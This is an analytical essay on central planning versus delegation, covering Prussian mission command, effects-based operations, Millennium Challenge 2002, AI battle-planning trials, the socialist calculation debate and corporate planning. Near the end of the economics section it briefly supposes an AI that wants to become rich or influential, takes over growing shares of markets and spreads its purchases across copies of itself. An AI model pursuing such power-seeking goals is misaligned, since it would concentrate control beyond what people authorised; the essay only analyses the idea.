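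The idea grew out of reforms that the Prussian army began after its defeat by Napoleon's forces at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, set it out in his 1869 instructions for commanders of large units. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes his advice to order "no more than is absolutely necessary" and not to plan beyond the situation one can foresee. Higher authorities should give shorter and more general orders, and each level below adds the detail it needs. Brooks's subsumption architecture had a similar safeguard, because its lower layers kept working if an upper one stalled. But Moltke's officers were supposed to know what their superiors wanted to achieve, while nothing in the bottom layer of Brooks's robot Allen represented what the upper layers were for.

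Some of mission command's reputation may be undeserved. Admirers often credit it with the Prussian victory at Königgrätz in 1866, although the army had not yet officially adopted it. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that loose interpretations have let writers use the term to mean whatever they like. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* praises mission command's speed and flexibility but says it should not be expected to supply a strategy.

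The German advance of 1914 shows one limit of letting commanders act on their own initiative. The plan required three armies to wheel through Belgium and northern France together. Sonnenberger points out in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* that this called for a different balance between initiative and synchronization than the war of 1870 had. In early September, Alexander von Kluck took the First Army across the Marne, although headquarters wanted him to stay back and guard the flank. When he turned west to meet a French attack, a wide gap opened between his army and its neighbour. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and the Germans retreated.

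The earlier calculation about stale readings helps explain both the appeal of mission command and this failure. A headquarters working from old reports leaves large errors even if its model is perfect, while a unit that corrects itself at every step keeps its errors small. But the unit corrects towards its own target. If two neighbouring armies aim for lines 40 kilometres apart, both can reach their lines exactly and the gap will remain.

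### Why more reports did not bring certainty

The historian Martin van Creveld studied this problem in *Command in War* (1985). *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, opens with his claim that an organization with too little information for its task can only process more information or redesign itself and the task to need less. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, a bookseller's site, he concluded that armies usually improved their command more by working around the limits of the technology they had than by adopting more advanced technology.

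Van Creveld thought that processing more information often increases the demand for it. A headquarters that learns how much ammunition each battalion has can ask about each company. It then needs more staff to read the answers, and they think of more questions. Meanwhile, company commanders spend time reporting that they could have spent watching the enemy. His worst example was Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead in separate helicopters, each supervising the next level down.

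Faster computers did not settle the question of central control. In *Crack in the Foundation*, H. R. McMaster (2003), then an army lieutenant colonel, argued that much of the Pentagon's reform programme rested on the unfounded assumption that information technology would give American forces near-certainty in war. Better sensors can locate a tank, but they cannot show what its commander will decide tomorrow.

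### Working back from effects

In effects-based operations, the concept at the centre of that dispute, planners start from the effect a commander wants, such as an enemy air force that stays on the ground. They model the enemy as a system of connected parts and work back to the actions that should produce the effect, which may or may not include destroying the enemy's forces.

The approach came from the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) traces it to Colonel John Warden and Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula. Warden saw an enemy as a system held together by a few vital centres. Deptula planned the attacks, and his first plan had a column headed "effects". The coalition attacked many parts of the system at once instead of working through a list. Operators shut down some Iraqi power plants to avoid attack, which gave the planners the effect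 they wanted without destroying the plants. After 38 days of bombing, the ground offensive lasted four days.

The magazine's publisher is an association that supports the Air Force, and the coalition was so much stronger than Iraq that it is hard to judge the planning method on its own merits. Even so, attacking everywhere at once was a sensible response to an adaptive enemy, because it left Iraq little time to adjust between the coalition's moves. Engineers can also describe a power grid fairly well in advance.

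US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the services, then made the approach much more ambitious by adding operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. These are methods for mapping an enemy's political, military and economic networks and tracing a desired effect back through them. Shakey's builders could list in advance what pushing a box would change, but nobody could reliably list the effects of cutting off a city's electricity, which might make a government negotiate or might rally its people behind it.

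### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command tested its concepts in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined simulations with live troops and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red forces against the American side, Blue. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) recalls that General William Kernan, the command's head, promised reporters "free play" in which Red could win. Van Riper had reason to be wary, because at an exercise the year before, according to War on the Rocks, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were.

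In the popular version of the story, Van Riper sent his orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, struck first and sank 16 ships, and the organizers then refloated the fleet. The Pentagon partly declassified his August 2002 report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, in 2024. According to the report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the simulated damage and found several major warships among the losses, but the controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major. Van Riper says they based the ruling on what Blue needed in order to continue.

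The rules also barred Red from starting a major attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning. When Red asked to shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's troops, the controllers refused because a computer was processing Blue's deployment plan and they could not stop or change it. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions directly to Red's units, so Blue no longer faced an independent opponent.

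The organizers had a practical defence, since the simulated forces had to match the live events they had scheduled. A spokesman quoted in Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002* said that the exercise had properly validated the major concepts. That claim is much harder to defend, because the command itself later conceded in a report that the limits on Red had grown until the outcome was scripted.

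Van Riper had opposed effects-based operations since the 1990s, so he wasn't a neutral witness. He also admits that the simulation wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, though correcting this saved only one ship. The sinking tested Blue's defences more than its planning method. His complaint that Blue seemed to make almost no use of diplomacy or public information is more relevant, because effects-based planning was supposed to combine these with force. The exercise therefore didn't show that the method fails, and it couldn't show that the method works against a thinking enemy once the organizers had taken control of Red.

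### Mattis's order and the replies

General James Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in 2007. On 14 August 2008, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he told his staff that they would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the concept. He objected that it required unattainable knowledge of the enemy and assumed that planners could predict how leaders and societies would react. He also said it encouraged headquarters to micromanage, gave subordinates unclear orders in a confusing vocabulary, and created a "counterproductive information appetite", much as van Creveld would have expected. He wanted clear statements of purpose, decisions by subordinates and constant feedback.

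His main example was Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006, which he attributed partly to similar ideas. A master sergeant who commented on Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) thought Israel's civilian leaders were more to blame.

Mattis made an exception for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure the effects of an action. This exception is the most useful part of his argument because it identifies where a detailed model is likely to work. He went too far when he wrote that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action in war. A commander who orders a battalion to hold a bridge is predicting that holding it will help. Mission command still depends on predictions, though fewer and cruder ones than effects-based planning needed.

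Defenders replied that Mattis had condemned a distorted version of the idea. Deptula said that Joint Forces Command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps, and two Air Force colonels blamed the command's "unworkable software approach to war". Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles neither inhibited initiative nor required perfect intelligence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, airmen suggest that asking about the desired outcome might have helped prevent the disaster in Iraq, where the commander had planned only for major combat. The defenders also suspected that the Army and Marines wanted to protect their budgets from air power.

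Van Riper conceded that the command's version had done the most damage. This supports the limited conclusion that the centre should ask what outcome it wants but should not rely on a detailed model of how a society will react. The version the Air Force kept is harder to criticise, partly because its claims are more modest. Moltke would have agreed with it if "effects-based" only means thinking about the purpose before acting.

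### Decisions that armies keep at the centre

Even armies that practise mission command do not delegate everything. The Strategy Bridge's *The Failed Thermostat* (2018) notes that American officers treat centralized planning and decentralized execution as an axiom, though commanders have differed in how much they centralized. Frederick the Great centralized both, while Napoleon at his best left room for initiatives he had not foreseen.

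Nuclear release is the clearest case for central control. Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons, because one officer's mistake could be irreversible and provoke a response that destroys the country. Nobody can learn the right policy by trial and error, either. But the central authority can be destroyed, so each British prime minister plans for that in advance by writing sealed letters that tell the commanders of missile submarines what to do if the government no longer exists.

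A wrong assignment usually does much less harm in air tasking. A headquarters issues a daily order that tells aircraft from several services where to go and when, and which tankers will refuel them. Aircraft are scarce and can reach distant parts of a war, but a ground commander who controlled them would tend to keep them nearby. Preparing the order takes about three days, and the enemy may have moved by then. Pilots and controllers therefore change the plan as they go, and the headquarters holds some aircraft back for requests it can't foresee.

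The case for centralizing supplies is partly arithmetical. Suppose each of 16 battalions needs an amount of ammunition that varies from day to day by about 10 tonnes either way, and each keeps a reserve of twice that. Together they hold 320 tonnes. If their needs vary independently, the variation in the total is only

$$\sqrt{16}\times 10 = 40$$

tonnes, so a shared reserve of 80 tonnes gives the total the same margin. The saving disappears if the enemy attacks all 16 at once, because their needs then rise together, and a shared reserve is no use to a battalion that the trucks can't reach.

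The four conditions explain much of this pattern. A platoon under fire faces rapid change and sees results within seconds, so it has to decide for itself even though its mistakes can be fatal. Supplies change more slowly, and a headquarters can count them and send more the next day, so delay does less harm. Nuclear release can't be undone and the opponent will respond to it, and these two conditions outweigh the advantage of a faster local decision.

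A headquarters should assign tankers because fuel given to one squadron is not available to another, and no squadron can see all the others' needs. The conditions leave out this reason. Unlike the pieces of Kirsh's jigsaw, the parts of an organization interfere with one another. The more they interfere, the stronger the case for deciding some things centrally, even when the centre knows less about each part than the people there do.

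### What planning software can do

The US Air Force tested AI planners against human staff in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The general who described the results said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that the developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

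The third experiment produced a much better result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which Henley wrote for the Air Force, reports that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of those people produced in about 19 minutes. This compares the best of several machines with typical human performance, and Henley does not explain who judged the plans or how. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organizers introduced its effects by hand. One participant thought some of the software's plans were about 80 per cent of a solution but gave her a good place to start.

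These experiments began with a problem that somebody had already defined. Defining the problem is harder, and *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on that skill. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote the analysis that a military staff prepares before anyone proposes a plan. Another model graded the analyses against requirements written by experts, and it agreed with four human planners about as often as they agreed with one another. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in one document and 33 per cent for judgements that a model had to infer.

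The models scored lowest, at 31 per cent, on working out what the commander still needed to know before deciding. Brooks thought the trick was to sense the world "appropriately", which requires knowing what to look for. The models were much better at handling the documents they were given than at choosing what to find out next. Letting them reason for longer made no consistent difference.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask people to write the same analyses, so nobody knows whether a human staff would score higher. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the company's Thunderforge project, a pilot of AI agents for planning at two regional commands. Planning is not yet automated from start to finish, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*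 (2026) calls designs that cover the whole official planning process "largely unexplored".

### Up to headquarters or down to units?

Officers and researchers disagree about where such software will move decisions. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects initiative to move downwards, because an enemy can destroy a headquarters or cut its links to its forces. AI could help by letting a small forward command post do planning that now takes a large staff. Kaushal still calls the argument for an all-powerful regional commander perfectly coherent, because AI can bring vast amounts of data to one place. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, expects a mixture of the two, because attacks launched from places thousands of miles apart still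 need coordination from above.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think AI will strengthen mission command. They imagine soldiers giving a group of machines a purpose and its limits, much as a commander does with a subordinate, provided the soldiers and machines share enough background to interpret the order the same way. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want software to condense reports going up and guidance going down, so that each level gets only what it needs. This resembles van Creveld's advice to need less information, though somebody has to decide what the software leaves out.

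Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, see AI as a threat to mission command. In a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025, a language model gave a team a plan that ignored limits on the team's resources. Half an hour into play the team realized the plan was flawed, yet one member still defended it by saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf admit their evidence is anecdotal, and the system used GPT-4o, now an old model. They also argue that such models by their nature cannot reason about situations without precedent. They cite a crisis exercise about China in which a model failed to mention Taiwan, but the students failed to mention it too.

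The war game does suggest that software can centralize decisions without anyone ordering it. If every battalion asks the same system for a plan and trusts the answer, they may all make the same mistake, even though each commander is formally free to choose. An enemy with a copy of the system could also predict their actions more easily.

How much armies delegate will depend as much on political trust as on the technology. Chinese army writers discuss giving front-line officers more authority, but the army is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and in its official self-criticism it doubts that junior officers can cope with uncertainty. Western governments may not want to delegate much either.

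Van Creveld's argument suggests watching how much information headquarters requests from its units. Software can easily read a million reports, but soldiers and sensors still have to produce them, so a headquarters that can read everything may ask for more than its units can supply. The DASH experiments and MA-Bench measured the quality of the plans, not who ended up making the decisions. Moltke's advice suggests a simple way to find out, by checking whether headquarters that adopt these tools issue shorter or longer orders.

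## Could enough computation replace the price system?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly compared Brooks's robots to a market because they had no central controller. The robots' parts communicate mainly through the world. One layer turns the wheels, the robot ends up near a wall, and another layer responds to the wall without any information about the first layer's goal. Kelly thought buyers and sellers do much the same through prices. A shopper can tell from the prices of eggs and shoes roughly how much other people want each of them, without meeting those people.

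If a flood closes a large copper mine, the price of copper rises. In response, a pump firm looks for a motor that needs less copper wire, a builder switches to plastic pipes, and scrap dealers pay more for old cable. None of them has to know about the flood, and nobody has to decide who should do without copper. Those who can replace copper most cheaply tend to give it up first.

One weakness of the comparison is that copper has a price only because people trade it, while a wall is there whether or not the robot senses it. A planner who took over all the buying and selling would have no price left to look at.

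### What computers were supposed to settle

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) sets out his reasoning before trying to refute it. A farmer who lives alone can choose between grazing and hunting without arithmetic, because he can see what each brings in. A ministry planning a railway has to choose between methods that use different amounts of steel, timber, engines and labour, all of which have thousands of other uses. Money prices let a builder add up the costs. But prices for engines and steelworks form only when different owners trade them, and a state that owns everything has nobody to trade with, so its planners would be "groping in the dark".

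The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A board would announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. This closed loop needs only a crude model of the economy.

Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1945 essay that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. He thought nobody could collect such facts and send them to a central board in time for it to use them, so the people who have them should make the decisions.

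Lange claimed in an essay published posthumously in 1967 that computers had ended the argument. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes him calling the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and suggesting that a computer could solve its equations in less than half a second. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, made a similar prediction in 2016 about large amounts of data. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) takes his remark from a paper by Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who quote it to disagree with it.

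According to the economist Don Lavoie's 1985 history of the debate, the two sides had talked past each other. Lange's side asked how to solve the equations of an economy that stands still. Mises and Hayek asked how anyone could write the equations down while tastes and methods kept changing. The quarrel in fact involves four problems, and faster computers help with them to very different degrees:

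- computing a good plan once all the facts are in the machine;
- gathering local knowledge, which people on the spot often never write down;
- creating knowledge, such as the price of copper after a flood, that exists only because people trade;
- giving people a reason to report what they know truthfully.

### How long would the calculation take?

Cottrell and Cockshott claimed in 1993 that the computers then available in the West could handle the planning of a whole economy, provided the planners chose efficient methods. They wanted to value each product by the labour that goes into it, including the labour in its materials. If $l_i$ is the direct work needed for one unit of product $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the amount of product $j$ used up in making it, the total labour $v_i$ satisfies

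$$v_i = l_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

A computer can estimate the total work needed to make each product by starting with the direct work, then adding the work needed to make its materials, then the work needed to make their materials, and so on. The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million products in the Soviet economy of 1983. If each uses 100 others, one round of the calculation takes 1.2 billion multiplications. If every round halves the error, 20 rounds reduce it about a millionfold, and an ordinary computer can do them in a minute or so. A calculation for ten times as many products would take only about ten times as long.

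Mises had already objected that counting labour time leaves out the cost of natural resources and treats all kinds of work as alike. The calculation also takes present methods of production as given. It measures the work a coat requires, but not whether the country should use its scarce wool and looms for coats or blankets.

That choice is an optimization problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), estimated how long it would take to solve. His essay discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, and the method its characters hoped to use, which is called linear programming. The planner chooses the amounts of $n$ goods to make a weighted total as large as possible, subject to $m$ limits on materials, machines and labour. With the best guaranteed methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps is proportional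 to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far from the best plan the planner is willing to end up. If the limits increase in number along with the goods, the time grows as $n^{3.5}$, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012 a desktop computer with good commercial software could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a plan must treat a winter coat in Smolensk and one in Moscow as different goods, or it will not send enough lorries to either city. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. People often repeat this figure without mentioning the locations. For example, P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* mentions Nove's 12 million products and then the thousand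 years, although Shalizi says a desktop could handle 12 million variables in minutes.

The thousand-year estimate also assumes a desktop computer, which no planning ministry would use. Suppose a desktop in 2012 did about $10^{11}$ arithmetic operations a second and solved the smaller problem in 100 seconds. It would need about 100,000 years for the larger one. The fastest supercomputers now do more than $10^{18}$ operations a second, ten million times as many, which would cut the time to about four days. Large linear programs are hard to split among many processors, so a real machine might reach 1 per cent of its top speed and need a year. A ministry could have had much of this speedup in 2012, because supercomputers were already far faster than desktops.

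Shalizi admitted that his factor of a thousand was arbitrary and might be more like a million, since a plan must also track goods that spoil by date. The same supercomputer would then take about 300 million years, even at full speed. So the answer depends on how finely a plan has to divide places and dates, which neither side has measured.

Accepting a slightly worse plan saves little time, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the error. Ignoring the weaker connections between goods would save a great deal of time. But then each computer would plan its own part of the economy largely independently of the others, and Shalizi points out that such computers would be very much like firms. He also cites Rob Axtell's result that people trading in pairs come close to a settled set of prices in a time that grows only as $n^2$, although the prices depend on the order of the trades. Trading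 was the fastest method Shalizi knew for computing something like a plan.

Fixed costs make the planner's problem even harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk uses fuel and a crew even if it carries nobody, and when such costs are common, no general method can find the best plan quickly. These costs also undermine the theorems that markets find the best allocation, so a planner would only need a better plan than the market produces. Shalizi's arithmetic does not show how long finding one would take, but it does show that Lange's estimate of half a second was far too optimistic.

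### Can AI write down what people know?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could solve much of the gathering problem. They assume an AI that can do all the mental work people do and ask who should then control a business. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, like those of a café chain. As long as knowledge of local tastes stays in a manager's head, the chain does better if she owns the ovens. Owning them lets her fall back on her own business if she quarrels with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes.

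Once software can record what she knows, headquarters can hold both the ovens and the knowledge. With two managers, central ownership is sure to be better if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs all the cafés together, and $\alpha$ is the share of a manager's contribution that she could realise without headquarters. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, coordination must make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

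A headquarters that can attend to only $K$ of its $N$ cafés needs a larger gain:

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and the same $\alpha$, the threshold is about 6 if headquarters can attend to 20 of them and about 1.2 if it can attend to all of them. AI that reads more reports therefore favours the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations that leave little data, and that local decisions can work better in turbulent times, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They mention Daron Acemoglu's 2023 essay, *Would AI–Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, as a policy analysis in a similar spirit.

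Press accounts have made the argument sound more decisive than it is. The columnist Thomas Edsall wrote that AI "blasts a gaping hole" in Hayek's thesis, in a passage that Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* reproduces. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's September 2025 draft of the chapter says that powerful AI shifts control towards the centre, but their abstract on the publisher's page says only that it "can shift" it. More importantly, their model compares two ways of owning one organization's assets and contains no market prices, so it cannot show that an economy could do without them.

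In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb also doubts that the model supports such sweeping conclusions about Hayek. He adds that knowledge could flow the other way, from headquarters to local owners. In a café chain, much of what the cafés do is already in a manual, while headquarters has unwritten skills in marketing and supply. If AI gave every café owner those skills, the owners might not need the chain. That depends on many people having access to strong AI, which Goldfarb expects but cannot guarantee.

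Hayek's defenders often appeal to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was driving, a skill he thought no theory of the motorcar could replace. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, so a machine can learn a skill that people can't fully explain. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrow task compared with a bank manager's sense that a borrower is hiding something. That may be true, but the reply depends on some tasks being too hard for AI, so it gets weaker as AI improves.

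The work of recording knowledge is a more lasting obstacle. cpwalker, who works on AI for lawyers, replied to the chapter in *Context Engineering* (2026), objecting that the model treats knowledge as either locked in a head or fully and freely available to the centre. A young company might accept risky contract terms for three years to win customers. An AI that learned from all its contracts would conclude that those terms were normal, and only a lawyer who was there would know which ones to ignore. Somebody also has to keep the records up to date. Soviet planning had the same trouble, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on his model.

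Suppose we change the café example so that coordination doubles the value of effort, making $\lambda$ 2, above the threshold of 1.6. If only 70 per cent of that value survives when software records what the managers know, the effective $\lambda$ is roughly 1.4, and the condition no longer guarantees that the centre should take over. cpwalker earns a living by preparing knowledge for AI and so has an interest in that work staying difficult, but nobody has yet measured how much value the process loses.

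### Knowledge that nobody has until people trade

Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, consider a planner with no limit on computing power or on the amount, speed or variety of data. They conclude that this planner still could not solve the economic calculation problem, because markets do more than add up information that already exists.

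The Walkman may be an example of this. Akio Morita, one of Sony's founders, launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said would have led to the Walkman, because people came to want it partly as a result of its existence. The surveys had asked people about something they had never used, so their answers were poor evidence. The launch was an experiment that showed people would buy it.

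This shows that somebody had to try the product, but not that only a person could have suggested it or that only a private firm could have made the trial. A planner could put a few thousand players in shops and see who buys them, but to learn how much people want them, the planner has to charge something and let customers refuse. Cottrell and Cockshott accept this, and their scheme keeps a market for consumer goods. When a critic said that this brings the market back in, Cockshott replied in *Notes for a critique of Brewster* (2009) that Lange and others whom Hayek opposed had also allowed a consumer goods market.

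Pricing machines and materials, the problem Mises started with, is harder. Lambert and Fegley (2023), in *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, restate his argument that the numbers needed for capital accounting come only from the bids of consumers and entrepreneurs. Linear programming offers an answer that Mises did not have in 1920. When a computer solves for the best plan, it also finds a shadow price for every scarce thing, which is how much the total being maximized would rise if the planner had one more unit. The planner can therefore calculate a value for a steelworks that nobody has ever sold.

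A shadow price depends on the uses the planner has thought of. If nobody has listed portable music players among the things the country could make, the plan will put too low a value on the machines that make small motors. Morita could buy those motors because he valued them more highly than other people did, and he risked his company's money on that opinion. A market lets people act on different views of the future at the same time, and losses weed out those who are wrong. A single plan rests on one view of the future, however much data went into it. A planner could keep some of this variety by giving many teams their own budgets and letting them compete for steel, but that recreates much of a market for machines.

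Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes another argument, from an earlier paper by Phelan, that machines make poor entrepreneurs because they do not care which outcome happens and people have to tell them what to care about. This is a weak objection to an AI that runs a company. Somebody can tell it to make a profit, or it may have acquired a goal in training, and either gives it a reason to prefer one bet to another.

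Choosing a goal is a more serious problem for a planner of the whole economy. It cannot aim for profit, because it sets the prices. As Shalizi explains, somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and make similar decisions about millions of other goods in every town. Lindblom's officials could not agree on how to weigh a handful of values. An AI with its own aims would not need agreement, but if those aims depended on what people want, it would still have to learn what they want.

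### Who would tell the planner the truth?

Suppose a Soviet factory can make 100 tonnes of wire a year, and the ministry sets each year's target 5 per cent above the last year's output. A manager who delivers 100 tonnes will miss the next target. One who claims the factory can make only 80 will meet the target for four more years, and may win a bonus each time. Judging factories by the quantity they produce can also reward poor quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), which also discusses *Red Plenty*, notes that a factory judged by the number of its products should prefer ten million defective ones to 9,999,999 excellent ones. The reviewer regards the allocation of materials as the bigger failing, however.

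Shalizi's view that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners is a little too strong, because some auctions reward honesty. If the highest bidder for a lorry wins it and pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the lorry is worth to them. But this works because the bidders spend their own money and keep what they buy, so using it means bringing back prices and property.

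An AI could catch many lies that a ministry missed. It could compare the factory's electricity use with its reported output, or inspect every reel of wire through a camera. Finding out what the manager could have achieved by trying harder would be much more difficult, since that never happened and left no record. The manager will also learn what the cameras cover, and has as much reason to hide things as Tanzania's farmers had.

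Competition makes some lies unprofitable, though it does not make people honest. A wire maker that exaggerates its costs loses the order to one that does not. Prices can still mislead when competition works badly. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* reports the complaint that investors now subsidise so many online services that no one knows what they cost.

### Planning inside large companies

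The same article raises an objection to Mises: "If capitalists can plan, why can't socialists?" Most people in rich countries work in organizations where a boss, not a price, decides what they do next. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon's story of a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows organizations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the view would be green whether the visitor approached the United States or the Soviet Union.

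Some of these companies plan in great detail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran software that told each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying that the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began to link its stores to headquarters by satellite, which let headquarters see what each store was selling. Central managers came to decide what each store stocked and in what quantities. Retailers of this kind grew, with warehouse clubs and supercentres increasing their share of American retail sales from 2.2 per cent in 1992 to 9.3 per cent in 2016, according to *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021).

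So central planning can work for a very large organization, and it did so long before language models. But Walmart's planners, who decide how many garden hoses to send to a store in Tulsa, learn what rubber is worth from manufacturers who can sell their hoses to somebody else. Walmart's wages reflect what other employers pay, and customers who dislike its prices can shop elsewhere. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* (2025) gives the example of ham hocks at the supermarket chain Publix, where managers can use market prices to estimate whether the ham will earn a profit and later check whether they were right. Shalizi thinks planning works inside firms because profit gives them a target that is "unambiguous and blinkered", so they can ignore everything that does not affect their accounts.

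Amazon combines central planning with a market. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite its scheme for predicting what customers will want and shipping goods towards them before they order, which is central planning based on a model. But Goldfarb points out that on Amazon's marketplace, independent sellers decide what to sell, while Amazon supplies the logistics and payments. A seller who guesses wrong about a new kind of bottle opener bears the loss, and Amazon can see from the sales which guesses were right.

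Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' market share has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. They link the rise partly to information technology, though they cannot yet say much about AI. This is evidence that better computers allow planning on a larger scale, but it doesn't show that planners can do without prices, because the four retailers still buy from thousands of suppliers and compete with one another. A company that bought all its suppliers and rivals would face Mises's problem, since it would have no outside prices to check its own against.

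### Running an economy and acting within one

An economy is poorly suited to a single plan on all four conditions. Circumstances change quickly for many goods, and a plan that takes four days to compute may be recent enough for coal but not for strawberries. An empty shelf is obvious at once, but it may take years to discover that a steelworks is in the wrong place. Managers and customers respond to the plan by hiding stocks and hoarding. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. Cosmos Institute notes that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system makes an irreversible bet with everyone's capital.

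Lange's planning board copes better than a planner who solves everything in advance, because it observes shortages and adjusts prices in response. It does badly with new products and steelworks, where there is little to observe until long after the decision.

An AI that only wants to become rich or influential does not have to solve these problems. If it runs the pump firm, it can read the price of copper without knowing about the flood. It benefits from what miners and builders know without having to gather that knowledge or persuade anyone to be honest. It also does not need to find the best plan for the whole country, because it profits if its pumps are somewhat better or cheaper than its rivals'. Its model can be small, though it has to cover what prices leave out, such as how a rival will respond. Whether it could also profit by predicting prices is a separate question, and trading firms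 have the best evidence on it.

As the AI succeeded and came to control more of the economy directly, it would learn less from prices and move closer to the position of Mises's planners. If it bought 1 per cent of the world's copper, the price would mostly reflect what other people know, but if it bought 60 per cent, the price would largely reflect its own decisions. It could try to preserve the information by dividing its purchases among copies of itself that bid separately, but copies that think alike may make the same mistakes.

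Mises and Hayek gave good reasons to doubt that anyone can run a whole economy from one plan, but they did not show that an agent in a market economy must stay small or weak. Governments, for example, tax and regulate economies they do not plan, and some collect more than a third of national output in taxes.

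## What does the record of megaprojects show?

A company that buys steel and copper at market prices does not have to plan an economy, but it must still plan what it builds with them. Large construction projects are good evidence about planning because planners record the expected cost and opening date in advance, and anyone can later compare these with the results.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford, began comparing projects' estimates with their results in the 1990s, starting with 258 transport projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database now holds more than 16,000 projects of over 20 types in 136 countries, going back to 1910. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), a review of *How Big Things Get Done* by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5 per cent of projects met their estimates of both cost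 and time, and only 0.5 per cent delivered the promised benefits as well.

Both figures come from a non-random sample, because a project can enter the database only if records of its estimate and outcome exist. Probably few of the 16,000 projects have figures for benefits, since *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) had both costs and benefits for only 327 of its 2,062 projects. The shares also don't distinguish projects that narrowly missed their targets from those that missed them badly.

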